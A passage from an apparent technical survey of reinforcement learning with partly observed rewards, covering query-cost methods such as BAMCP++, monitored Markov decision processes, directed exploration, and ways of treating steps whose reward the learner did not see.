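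A similar problem arises when several rewards matter only in combination. Suppose one branch in Early Fork gives a total reward of 1.6 for certain, and the other has two steps that each give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Learning that one of these steps gives 1 raises the second branch's expected total to 1.5, which is still less than 1.6. Knowing either reward alone therefore has no value, though knowing both is worth 0.1 per episode.

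Krueger and colleagues call this first estimate greedy and also test an "omniscient" one, which assumes the agent already knows every other reward. In the example, the omniscient estimate gives each of the two rewards a value of 0.1. This counts the same gain twice, but it does lead the agent to query.

### Tests on a chain and a long Y

Krueger and colleagues tested these rules in environments whose layout the agent knew. They used Thompson sampling to choose ordinary actions and a separate rule to choose queries. The main competing method used the same N for every state and action, and chose it by simulation. It drew an environment from the agent's beliefs, estimated how well the agent would do over the remaining episodes with different values of N, and kept the best value. To save computation, the simulated agent learnt queried rewards without having to travel to them. Two simpler baselines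 used hand-tuned limits, such as 25 queries for each state and action.

One environment was a chain of 10 states with a reward only at the end, taken from *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016). An agent must move right at every step to earn anything, and one that explores inefficiently needs on the order of 2^10, or about 1,000, episodes to learn this. The other environment was a "long Y", a Late Fork of length 10 in which only the last two states are worth querying. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10.

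The value-of-information rules did better on the long Y because they did not query the rewards of unavoidable states. On the chain, they earned higher rewards than the simulation method but did worse once query costs were subtracted. Results on a 4 × 4 grid were similar to those on the chain. Krueger and colleagues used k = 1 throughout and suggest that a smaller k might have helped.

The rules also made the agent query too little in the early episodes, when an answer would have been useful for longest. They estimated the value of information from a single environment drawn from the agent's beliefs. A reward can be worth knowing on average but make no difference in many individual draws, and for those draws the estimate is zero. On the chain with the higher query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty and the agent's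 somewhat optimistic initial beliefs. They also warn that the tests are not a rigorous comparison of the methods.

### Making knowledge part of the state

Schulze and Evans treat choosing actions and queries as a single planning problem. They include the agent's beliefs in its state, which turns the task into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A query that changes the agent's beliefs then moves it to a different state, and ordinary planning methods can compute that state's value. If the agent doesn't query, it sees ⊥ instead of the reward, and its beliefs about rewards stay the same.

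Suppose a bandit has two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, each query costs c = 0.5, and the agent has 15 steps. The agent initially estimates each arm's success rate at 0.5. Under the initial beliefs that Schulze and Evans use, observing one success raises the estimate for that arm to 0.75, and observing one failure lowers it to 0.25. Without queries, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step. If it queries the first pull, half of the time it sees a success, stays with that arm and expects 0.75 per step. Otherwise, it switches to the other arm and expects 0.5. The average is 0.625, so the query adds 0.125 to the expected reward of each later step. This gain covers the query cost after four later steps and reaches 1.75 over all 14.

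The number of possible beliefs again makes exact planning impractical, so Schulze and Evans start from an approximate method called BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. Before each real step, BAMCP runs many simulated futures and records them in a search tree, whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation has four stages:

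1. Draw one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Follow the tree, choosing at each point the action with the highest average simulated return plus a bonus for actions that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
3. On leaving the tree, add one new node and play out the remaining steps with a fast, simple policy. This is the rollout.
4. Add the simulated return to the averages of all the actions on the path.

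The agent then takes the action with the highest average return. As the number of simulations grows, this converges to the best policy given the agent's beliefs. Schulze and Evans adapt BAMCP to rewards that cost c to observe by letting the tree branch on the reward only after a query and subtracting c from the return for each query.

### Why plain tree search queries too little

A query looks worthwhile only if the rest of the simulation uses the answer. In the example above, an agent that queries once and then pulls arms at random still averages 0.5 per step, so the simulated query appears to lose 0.5 instead of gaining 1.25. BAMCP's rollouts are close to random in this way because they use a Q-learning agent that has learnt only from real observations, and at the start there are none. Even if one simulated arm has just given a reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is still as likely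 to choose the other arm.

Schulze and Evans describe the result as a vicious circle. The rollout agent can improve only if the real agent queries, and the real agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns. Simulated queries don't lead to higher returns until the rollout agent has improved.

Their version, BAMCP++, makes two changes. The first, delayed tree expansion, runs several rollouts from a new node before the search starts choosing among that node's actions. A single rollout is noisy, so an unlucky one can make the search neglect a worthwhile query. Averaging several rollouts makes this less likely.

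The second change lets the rollout agent learn during the simulation. Each simulation starts with a copy of the real Q-learning agent and updates it with the rewards from simulated queries. If a simulated query shows that an arm gives high rewards, the copy pulls that arm more often for the rest of the simulation, and the gain counts toward the query's estimated value. This makes each simulation slower but keeps the guarantee of convergence.

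### How BAMCP++ performed

Schulze and Evans first compared BAMCP and BAMCP++ on a bandit whose arms gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of c = 0.5 and up to 40 steps. Both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations before each step. With more than 15 steps, BAMCP++ scored about as much as an agent that always pulls the better arm and makes three queries. Over 40 steps, such an agent would average 0.8 × 40 − 1.5 = 30.5, compared with 20 for random pulls. BAMCP stayed closer to the random score. In a 30-step version, it almost never queried, although the best policy would certainly query on the first few steps.

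BAMCP++ had trouble with short horizons. At 12 steps, the best policy given the agent's beliefs still queries, but BAMCP++ did not do so reliably. At 15 steps, it still rated not querying higher after 100,000 simulations. Most simulated futures that begin with a query go badly, because the agent has to play almost perfectly afterwards to recover the query cost in so few steps.

Plain BAMCP has the same weakness when rewards are free to observe. Schulze and Evans tested it on a task with two loops, where the agent must complete the better loop to benefit. BAMCP did well with loops of four steps, but its performance fell quickly on longer loops, until it was no better than simple Q-learning. The uncertain loop is worth exploring because the agent can repeat it many times if it proves better, but the simulations rarely included those repetitions.

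On a Late Fork with three states, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score when it had more than 17 episodes. It never queried the rewards for the two unavoidable steps but often queried at the fork.

For larger tasks, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with Q-learning using two simpler rules for when to query. The first-N rule queries each action in each state only on the first N visits. The second rule, a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic for tasks with many states, keeps querying while the cost of a fixed number of queries is less than the most the agent could still gain over the remaining episodes. The tasks were forks of different sizes and 25 random problems, each with five states and three actions. Each query cost 0.5, and an agent could earn at most 1 per episode on the forks.

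| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems (average) | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
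| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 43.2 | 40.1 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random problems, BAMCP++ earned more than the first-N rule without making more queries. These problems suited BAMCP++ because Schulze and Evans generated them from the same distribution it used as its initial beliefs. The mind-changing heuristic came last even though the researchers tuned it separately for each row. With a single setting, it queried far too much.

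On the forks, BAMCP++ led with 30 episodes and the first-N rule led with 50. The biggest gap was on the largest Early Fork (10 states, 250 steps), where BAMCP++ dropped from 79% of the maximum score with 30 episodes to 66% with 50, while the first-N rule rose from 79% to 86%. The first-N rule makes its queries early regardless of their value, and a longer task gives the agent more time to benefit from them. BAMCP++ had to search a much larger tree with the same 200,000 simulations.

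The tasks also favoured the first-N rule. Every reward was 0 or 1, which limits the variance, and the best two actions rarely had similar average rewards, so one value of N suited all the tasks. Schulze and Evans point out that other tasks might combine rewards with a variance of 1 and rewards with a variance of 1,000. An agent would need 1,000 times as many observations of the second kind to estimate both averages equally well.

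When Tucker and colleagues later repeated the bandit experiment, the bandit form of the mind-changing heuristic beat BAMCP++ and needed much less computation. It also scored about as much as perfect play minus the cost of three queries, but at shorter horizons, where BAMCP++ was no better than chance.

The algorithms with regret guarantees scored below chance at their usual settings. Under the formula given earlier, Fixed-N never stops querying within 40 steps, and 40 queries cost 20, as much as random pulls earn. Fixed-N and Delta Max Regret matched or beat the other two algorithms only when Tucker and colleagues raised δ, the permitted chance of failure, to values such as 50, which are too large to be probabilities.

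### Choosing rewards from recorded experience

An agent that learns from recorded experience can obtain a state's reward without travelling to that state. Chaudhari and colleagues studied which states are most worth labelling in this setting. In small tasks, the best sets contained states on the path to high returns and, where actions had random outcomes, nearby states from which the agent could get back to that path. They also included traps, even when the agent could label only a few states. The learner replaced missing rewards with either zero or the lowest possible reward, and an unlabelled trap looks harmless when its reward is set to zero.

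No simple rule chose good sets of states to label in every task. In a task with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling 30% of states at random gave an average return of 0.5 out of 1. Favouring the states that appear most often in the data gave 0.1, because the data rarely included the passage. In a task where the agent walks along a cliff, random labelling gave an average return of −1,275, while favouring the states that the agent's current policy visits gave −93.

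Searching for the best set of states to label is not feasible, because with 50 states and 25 labels there are about 10^14 possible sets. Adding one state at a time, choosing whichever improves the trained policy most, came close to the best result with at most 1,250 trials. But each trial requires someone to measure the true return of a new policy, which is the kind of feedback the labels were supposed to save. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) changes the setting by keeping the acquired labels and training a reward model on them, so a label can also help predict the rewards of other states.

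### Why these methods do not carry over to deep networks

The first-N rule counts visits to each state. An agent that learns from camera or screen images may never see exactly the same image twice, so every visit counts as the first and the agent queries the reward at every step.

Under the value-of-information rule, the agent must keep a separate belief about every reward and make a new plan for each reward it might learn. A task with 10 states and two actions needs 20 plans. With a neural network, each plan could require another training run. Krueger and colleagues gave their agents the layout of the task. They expect that estimating the value of information, or recognising unavoidable states, would be hard without a model of where actions lead. Lindner and colleagues make a related calculation possible with a neural reward model by approximating the agent's beliefs and comparing only a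 few candidate policies.

BAMCP++ needs beliefs from which it can sample complete environments, and it needs many simulations. In the random problems, the agent chose among three actions at each step, each with or without a query, which gave it six options. Seven such choices can form 279,936 sequences, more than the 200,000 simulations BAMCP++ ran before each step. At that rate, 100 real steps take 20 million simulations, and deep reinforcement learning agents often train for millions of steps. Longer tasks also need longer simulations, because an early query may yield a net gain only many steps later, and only if the simulated agent uses the answer well.

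## How can an agent explore when its actions determine which rewards it sees?

In active reinforcement learning, an agent can see a reward immediately by incurring a query cost. In a monitored Markov decision process, it may first have to walk to a button or wait for an expert. Seeing a reward can therefore require many planned steps, and the agent has to learn how both the monitor and the task work.

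### The formal model

In the framework of *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), the environment's reward, r_e, depends only on the environment's state and action, and the monitor's reward, r_m, depends only on the monitor's state and action. The agent always sees r_m. The monitor function takes r_e and the monitor's state and action, and shows the agent either a number or ⊥. The monitor's next state can also depend on what the agent did in the environment, such as bumping into a button.

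The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards:

Return = Σ γ^(t−1) · (r_e + r_m)

Because r_e does not depend on the monitor, the agent can learn a reward while the monitor is on and rely on it while the monitor is off. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that treating an unseen reward as a delayed one is not enough, because the reward may never arrive. For example, if a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the water may dry before the owner returns, so the robot never receives a complaint about the spill.

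The theory usually assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥. A monitor that clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as many deep learning programs do, is not truthful. In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns 2 one way and loses 10 the other, for a total of −8, while a round trip between B and C earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0. With clipping, both trips appear to earn 0.

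The agent is guaranteed to be able to learn the best policy if two further conditions hold. It must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other, and the monitor must reveal every environment reward in at least some circumstances. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning then converges. The algorithm keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average in every update. As long as the agent keeps exploring, each average approaches the true expected reward, and the updates approach those of ordinary Q-learning.

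The proof does not establish how long this takes. On a 3 × 3 grid, a learner that always saw the reward converged up to twice as fast as one that relied on averages, and the difference was largest when the rewards were noisy.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

If the monitor never reveals some reward, the agent may be unable to find the best policy however long it explores. To make this precise, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues define two problems as indistinguishable to the agent if they have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, and if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both.

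A problem is solvable if a single policy is best in all the problems that the agent cannot distinguish from it, and unsolvable otherwise. Suppose one cell of a grid always shows ⊥, and its true reward could be +1 or −1. The best policy visits the cell if the reward is +1 and avoids it otherwise, but the agent cannot find out which reward it is. It can still learn that walking to a visible coin is better than wandering among empty cells. An unsolvable problem is hopeless if the agent cannot learn even this much, as when the monitor shows ⊥ everywhere. The agent can then only maximise the monitor's own rewards.

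One proposal for unsolvable problems that are not hopeless is to choose the minimax-optimal policy, which has the highest return in the worst of the problems the agent cannot distinguish from its own. With a truthful monitor, this means assuming that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Alireza Kazemipour and colleagues, gives an example with three actions. One leads to a snake and one to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the chest is there. Its behaviour also depends on the lowest reward it assumes is possible. With a minimum of −10, the agent makes a long detour around a cell whose reward is hidden, but with a minimum of 0, it treats the cell as empty.

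Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a problem is unsolvable if there is any reward the agent can never see. A Late Fork with such a reward in the corridor is unsolvable under their definition but solvable under the first, because every policy collects that reward and so it cannot affect which branch is best. The minimax-optimal policy is the same under either definition, because assuming the worst about an unavoidable reward lowers every policy's return equally.

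### The corridor in numbers

Even in a solvable problem, the agent has to choose actions that let it see the rewards. Suppose the corridor with two coins has six cells, and the agent starts in the second from the left, next to the small coin. The small coin is worth 1 and the large coin 10. Collecting either ends the episode, and γ = 0.95. The agent can push the button as it makes its first move, and then loses 1 point per step while the monitor is on. An optimistic agent assumes that each coin it has not seen is worth 10, the highest possible reward.

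| Plan | Return the optimistic agent expects | True return | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, monitor off | 10.0 | 1.0 | Nothing |
| Left, monitor on | 9.0 | 0.0 | The small coin is worth 1 |
| Right, monitor off | 8.6 | 8.6 | Nothing |
| Right, monitor on | 4.9 | 4.9 | The large coin is worth 10 |

As with a query cost, the optimistic agent expects looking only to lower its return, so it chooses the first plan in every episode and earns 1 each time. If it pushed the button once on the way to the small coin, it would earn 0 instead of 1 in that episode, but it would then go right with the monitor off and earn 8.6 in every later episode.

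### Going where the agent has been least

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, in *Beyond Optimism*, separate exploring from earning. Their method, directed exploration, counts how often the agent has taken each joint action in each joint state, where "joint" covers both the environment and the monitor. At each step, it does the following:

1. Find the state-action pair with the lowest count, N, and make it the goal. A fixed order settles ties, so that the agent does not change its goal halfway there.
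2. Calculate β = log t / N, where t is the number of steps so far.
3. If β is above a threshold, take the next action towards the goal. Otherwise, take the action with the highest Q-value.

In the corridor, collecting the small coin with the monitor on is one of these pairs. The agent eventually tries this pair because it has tried the others more often, regardless of the return it expects.

To reach its goal, the agent needs directions. It gets them from a successor function, which estimates how often the agent will visit a goal pair g in the future, with later visits discounted. The agent learns it by Q-learning, with the reward replaced by a signal that is 1 when the agent takes the goal action in the goal state and 0 otherwise:

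S_g(s, a) ← (1 − α) · S_g(s, a) + α · (signal + γ · max S_g(s′, a′))

The agent always knows where it is and what it has just done, so this signal is always available and the agent can learn to navigate without observing any rewards. With γ = 0.95, a first visit to the goal counts for 0.86 from three steps away and 0.81 from four, so the agent prefers the shorter route. If moves have random outcomes, the discount gives little weight to rare long delays, so the agent may choose a route that is usually quick but occasionally very slow.

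The agent still needs a reward model to estimate the rewards it does not observe when it updates its Q-values. But errors in the model no longer affect where the agent explores, so they do not prevent it from collecting the observations that would correct them.

### Why exploration takes a shrinking share of the time

The convergence argument counts the steps the agent spends exploring. Suppose it can reach any pair from anywhere in at most D steps on average. It sets out for a pair only if log t / N is above the threshold, so by step t it has set out for that pair at most about log t / threshold + 1 times. Multiplying by D and by the number of pairs gives:

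Expected exploration steps < (number of pairs) · D · (log t / threshold + 1)

With 20 pairs, D = 10 and a threshold of 1, the limit is about 2,040 steps out of the first 10,000, or 20%. Out of the first million it is about 2,960 steps, or 0.3%, so in the long run the agent spends almost all its time collecting reward. It also never abandons a pair for good, so every count grows without limit. If a pair's count stayed fixed, β would eventually rise above the threshold as log t grew. If the monitor is truthful and reveals every reward under some conditions, the Q-values converge to the correct ones.

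The proof holds for any method of reaching the goals that has a finite D, including moving at random. It guarantees that the agent eventually learns the best policy, but not that it learns quickly. The successor function is used to make D small.

### Tests with five monitors

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested the method in eight small environments. In most of them, the agent had to reach a large coin worth 1 without settling for a small coin worth 0.1. Some also contained quicksand or toxic clouds, which cost 0.1 or 10 points. They ran each environment with all rewards visible and with five monitors:

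| Monitor | How the agent sees a reward | Monitor reward | Training steps, relative to full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance: non-zero rewards appear half of the time, zeros always | None | 1× |
| Ask | It asks | −0.2 per request | 3× |
| Button | It pushes a button to turn the monitor on | −0.2 per step while on, −2 if still on when the episode ends with a coin | 2× |
| Random experts | It picks the one expert out of four who is available | −0.2 for the right expert, +0.001 for a wrong one | 10× |
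| Level up | It completes a sequence of actions without a mistake | −0.2 per action in the sequence | 20× |

The competing methods were optimism, random exploration and three kinds of bonus for rarely tried actions. All of them used a reward model to estimate the rewards the agent didn't see. In each case, 100 agents were trained with different random seeds, and their learnt policies were tested without exploration. Directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every monitor and environment in the main comparison. Pure optimism was best when the environment was deterministic and all rewards were visible. In River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward, directed exploration did no worse than the other methods, but not significantly better.

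Visit counts from one River Swim run with the button monitor show why the other methods struggled. Over 40,000 steps, directed exploration tried every pair between 374 and 3,425 times. The other methods rarely took most actions with the monitor on, and never took some of them.

These tests measure the final policy and leave out the reward the agent lost while learning it. An empty 6 × 6 grid with the ask monitor has 360 pairs (36 cells × five moves × two monitor actions). In 15,000 training steps, the least-visited pair can have at most 41 visits, so β is still at least 0.23. This is above the threshold of 0.01, so the agent explored throughout training. It asked for the reward on about half of the steps, which lost it about 1,500 points. An agent that already knew the way could have collected about 1,360 large coins in the same time. The agent's regret, the measure used for bandits, would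 therefore be very high.

### Hiding half of the non-zero rewards

Under the random monitor, observing rewards carries no penalty and the agent cannot influence which rewards it sees. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling report that this monitor made the standard methods settle on poor policies rather than just learn more slowly, but only slightly affected directed exploration.

They blame the reward model, whose early errors distort the Q-values. The settings of their experiment suggest how this can happen. The optimistic agent starts with a Q-value of 1 for every action, and its reward model starts with random values between −0.1 and 0.1. In most of the deterministic environments, the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old Q-value completely. Suppose the agent reaches the large coin for the first time and sees ⊥, which happens half of the time. If its reward model predicts 0.02,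 the Q-value for taking the coin drops from 1 to 0.02. Once the agent has seen the small coin's reward of 0.1, it may keep going there instead. Directed exploration sends the agent back to the large coin regardless of the Q-values, so it soon sees the true reward.

Despite the 50% figure, this monitor hides far fewer than half of the rewards, because zeros are always visible. On the empty grid, the shortest route to the large coin has ten steps with zero reward and one with a reward of 1, so an agent that follows it sees about 95% of its rewards. The result therefore shows that hiding a few important rewards can mislead an agent that sees nearly all the others.

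Because the monitor never hides a zero, a blank also reveals that the reward is not zero. On the empty grid, which has no toxic clouds, a blank can only come from a coin. None of the agents used this clue, because their reward models learnt only from visible rewards. A genuine random spot-check would hide zeros as often as other rewards, so a blank would not provide this clue.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling note in their appendix that the standard methods still observed rewards relatively well under the random monitor, and observed far too few only when they had to act to see them. The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Under random observation, a better initial reward model might be enough, but an agent that has to push a button to see rewards needs an incentive to do so.

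### Planning which rewards to see

Directed exploration tries every state-action pair about equally often, even those that reveal nothing. This takes much more work when experts are added. On the 6 × 6 grid, the random experts monitor has four states and four actions, which raises the number of pairs from 360 to 2,880. The agent also needs a separate successor table for each pair.

Kazemipour and colleagues instead have the agent learn a model of the environment and the monitor and use it to plan. They start from an existing method that adds a bonus to each estimated reward, in proportion to 1/√N, so that the agent tries actions it knows little about. Their first change is to give each unknown its own bonus:

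Planned reward = estimated r_e + b₁/√N_e + estimated r_m + b₂/√N_m + b₃/√N

Here N_e is the number of times the agent has seen the environment reward for that environment state and action. N_m is the number of times it has taken the monitor action in that monitor state, and N is the number of times it has tried the joint pair. The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ control how strongly the agent explores. Suppose all three are 1, and the agent has tried a joint pair 100 times but seen its environment reward only 4 times. The bonus for not knowing where the action leads is 0.1, while the bonus for not knowing the reward is 0.5. N_e combines observations from all monitor states, so the agent does not have to relearn a reward with one expert present if it has already seen that reward with another.

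If a reward is never visible, N_e stays at zero, and an optimistic agent would keep returning to look for it. The second change is therefore to assume that any reward the agent has never seen has the lowest possible value. This causes a problem when a good reward can be seen, but only rarely. After a few visits without seeing the reward, the agent assumes it has the lowest value and stays away, so it never finds out that the reward is good.

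The third change deals with this by adding a second learner, whose only aim is to see rewards the agent has not yet seen. In an "observe" episode, the agent follows this learner, and in an "optimize" episode it follows the cautious one. For each pair whose environment reward is still unknown, the second learner earns an amount equal to the highest plausible chance of seeing that reward. After N attempts that all gave a blank, this is:

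Highest plausible chance = 1 − e^(−b/N)

With b = 3, this is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually pursues rewards less if they never appear. If the true chance of seeing a reward were 5% per attempt, the probability of missing it 100 times in a row would be only 0.6%, so the agent is unlikely to give up on such a reward by mistake.

In the theoretical version, all the observe episodes come first. In the experiments, the limit on their number grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. With the listed settings, observe episodes make up nearly all of the first 1,460 or so episodes and fewer than 400 of the next 8,500.

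### How the bound depends on visibility

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long learning takes in a monitored problem. Let ρ be the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, |S| and |A| the numbers of joint states and actions, and H the maximum length of an episode. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about this many steps, ignoring constants and logarithms:

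|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

Halving ρ doubles the bound, and halving ε multiplies it by eight. At γ = 0.99, the discount term alone contributes a factor of ten billion. The formula describes how the difficulty grows but cannot predict the number of steps needed in practice.

The chance of seeing a reward, ρ, affects the bound only when 1/ρ is larger than roughly the number of joint states, |S|. Otherwise, learning where actions lead takes longer than learning the rewards, and |S| replaces 1/ρ in the formula. A 6 × 6 grid with an on/off monitor has 72 joint states, so lowering ρ would raise the bound only once ρ fell below about 1.4%. This also explains Efroni and colleagues' result that one query per episode can be enough.

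Below that level, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ρ in general. Kazemipour and colleagues show this with a K-armed bandit in which each reward appears with probability ρ. In the worst case, finding an arm within ε of the best takes a number of pulls proportional to K/(ρε²). The 1/ρ factor here matches the 1/p factor for random observation.

The bound still holds when some rewards are never visible, because ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. In that case, however, it guarantees only the minimax-optimal policy, which may be far from the best one.

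### Results with and without a known monitor

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their method with directed exploration on 48 benchmarks, each pairing one of the eight earlier environments with one of the five monitors or with full visibility. Their method did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. As in the earlier tests, the scores come from separate test episodes and exclude the penalties the agent incurred while learning.

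They also built a grid called Bottleneck, in which some cells never reveal their reward. When the button monitor was on, the agent could see the other rewards every time in one version and 5% of the time in another. The new method found the minimax-optimal policy in both versions but took much longer at 5%. This slowdown is consistent with the bound, which allows for random transitions that take a long time to learn. But moves in Bottleneck are deterministic, so learning the rewards takes a larger share of the time.

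Directed exploration kept entering the hidden cells. Its reward model's predictions started close to zero and no observed reward ever corrected them, so the cells appeared harmless. The failure was partly due to this starting value. When the researchers started the predictions at −10 instead, directed exploration eventually learnt to avoid the cells, though it still did worse, especially with monitors that had many states and actions.

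The hidden cells in Bottleneck subtracted 10 points, as the cautious agent assumed. The test therefore shows that the agent can follow the minimax-optimal policy, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when the hidden rewards are good. The agent would have avoided the cells even if they had held high rewards, and directed exploration might then have scored higher.

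Further tests removed parts of the algorithm. Without the worst-case assumption, the agent did well when it could eventually see every reward, but when some rewards were permanently hidden, it kept visiting those cells forever. Without the observe episodes, it did well when a look always succeeded, because it could then conclude from one failed look that a reward was hidden. When a look succeeded only 5% of the time, it gave up on rewards it could have seen.

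If the agent knows in advance how the monitor works, it doesn't have to estimate the chance of seeing a reward and only has to learn the environment. In Bottleneck with 5% visibility, knowing this reduced the steps needed to find the minimax-optimal policy by 30% on average. The agent also learnt about as fast with several experts to choose from as with the simpler ask monitor. Directed exploration cannot easily use this knowledge because it does not plan with a model.

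### Rewards that resemble one another

Both methods count visits to individual states, so they work only when there are few enough states to list. Mohammedalamen and Bowling extend monitored problems to agents that generalise between states, including agents with neural networks.

Generalisation can also let the agent learn about rewards it never observes. The definition of an unsolvable problem allows a hidden reward to take any value, whatever the agent has seen elsewhere. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues give the example of a robot that gets feedback when it washes the dishes but is never watched when it waters the plants. If it treats the two rewards as unrelated, it can never learn whether spilling water on the living-room floor is bad. It can work this out from the feedback it has already received in the kitchen if it recognises a spill there as the same kind of event.

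## What should a learner do with the steps whose reward it did not see?

A learner can treat a step whose reward it did not see in four ways. It can discard the step, count its reward as zero, impute the reward by estimating it from similar visible ones, or compensate by giving extra weight to the rewards it does see.

How a learner treats the steps whose reward it did not see affects both the bias and the noise of its estimates. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Noise is the random variation around the average estimate, measured here by the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n.

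Suppose an action always earns r, and the learner sees this reward with probability p. Let o be 1 when it sees the reward and 0 otherwise, and let r̂ be a reward model's prediction. For r = 1, p = 0.1 and r̂ = 0.8, the four treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Value used for the step | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | r if seen, otherwise none | 1 | 0, but with a tenth of the data |
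| Zero-fill | o · r | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | o · r / p | 1 | 9 |
| Impute | r if seen, otherwise r̂ | 0.82 | 0.0036 |

### Discarding and zero-filling

If every reward has the same independent chance of being visible, Q-learning can skip the steps whose reward it did not see without introducing bias, because each update needs only one reward. A policy-gradient method that adds up the rewards of an episode cannot skip steps this way, because leaving a reward out of the sum is the same as counting it as zero. It could avoid bias by keeping only the episodes in which it saw every reward, but if each reward has a 90% chance of being visible and an episode lasts 200 steps, it would keep fewer than one episode in a billion.

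Under the same assumption, zero-filling biases the estimated returns but does not change which policy is best. The average value recorded for a step is p · r + (1 − p) · 0 = p · r, so every policy's expected return is multiplied by p. At p = 0.1, true returns of 50 and 40 become 5 and 4.

This no longer holds if some rewards or costs are always visible, as query costs and monitor rewards are. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, which the learner sees 10% of the time, and has a cost of 0.2, which it always sees. The true net reward is 0.8, but filling in unseen rewards with zero gives an average of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the learner avoids the action.

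Zero-filling also fails when visibility depends on the action. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, which the learner sees 20% of the time, and another earns 0.5, which it sees 80% of the time. The zero-filled averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner picks the worse action and loses half of the available reward. Discarding the unseen steps gives the correct averages, 1 and 0.5, because each average includes only the rewards the learner saw for that action.

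Zero-filling has the opposite effect on harmful actions, making them look better than they are. If an action loses 10 points but the learner sees the loss only 1% of the time, its zero-filled average is −0.1. It then looks better than an action with an always-visible loss of 0.5, although it does 20 times as much harm. If the loss is never visible, the action looks harmless, and training can steer the agent towards it. Discarding the unobserved steps does not solve this last problem, because the learner then has no reward data for the action and relies on its initial estimate.

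Discarding these steps can change which actions the learner tries, even when it leaves the averages correct. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated trials of 200 patients with two treatments that each worked 90% of the time. When half of one treatment's outcomes were missing, UCB gave that treatment to about two-thirds of the patients, because it explores treatments with fewer observed outcomes. A greedy rule, which always picks the treatment with the highest current estimate, gave it to about 37%.

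These shifts matter when one treatment is better. With success rates of 10% and 20%, UCB normally gave the better treatment to 70–80% of patients, but this fell to about 50% when half of the worse treatment's outcomes were missing.

### Weighting the rewards the learner sees

Inverse-probability weighting divides each visible reward by its chance of being visible. At p = 0.1, each visible reward counts ten times, to make up for the nine that the learner misses on average. The average is p · (r/p) = r, so there is no bias. The average of the squared value is p · (r/p)² = r²/p, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

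Added variance = r²/p − r² = r² · (1 − p)/p

| p | Added variance | Steps needed for a typical error of 10% of r | Rewards seen in those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | r² | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 9r² | 900 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99r² | 9,900 | 99 |

When p is the same everywhere, weighting only rescales the zero-filled values, so the noise relative to the average doesn't change. Weighting helps when p differs between actions. In the example with visibilities of 20% and 80%, it restores the averages to 1 and 0.5.

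A learner that weights each observed reward by 1/p, where p is the probability of observing it, can still miss rarely observed rewards. Suppose an action always loses 10 points but reveals the loss only 1% of the time. The loss counts as −1,000 when the learner sees it and as 0 otherwise. After 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that the learner has not seen the loss at all. If p is zero, the learner never sees the reward, so no weight can help.

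Weighting is also noisier than discarding when both are unbiased. Suppose every reward is 1 and the learner sees 7 rewards in 100 steps, although the probability of seeing each one is p = 0.1. Discarding gives an average of 1, while weighting gives 7/(100 × 0.1) = 0.7. If the learner replaces p with the fraction it saw, 0.07, weighting also gives 1. Mahrooghi and colleagues note that weighting, averaging within groups and the doubly robust method described below give identical estimates when the learner can calculate a separate average for every combination of arm and side variable. The methods differ when the learner meets many situations only once, as in deep reinforcement learning.

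### Baselines and doubly robust estimation

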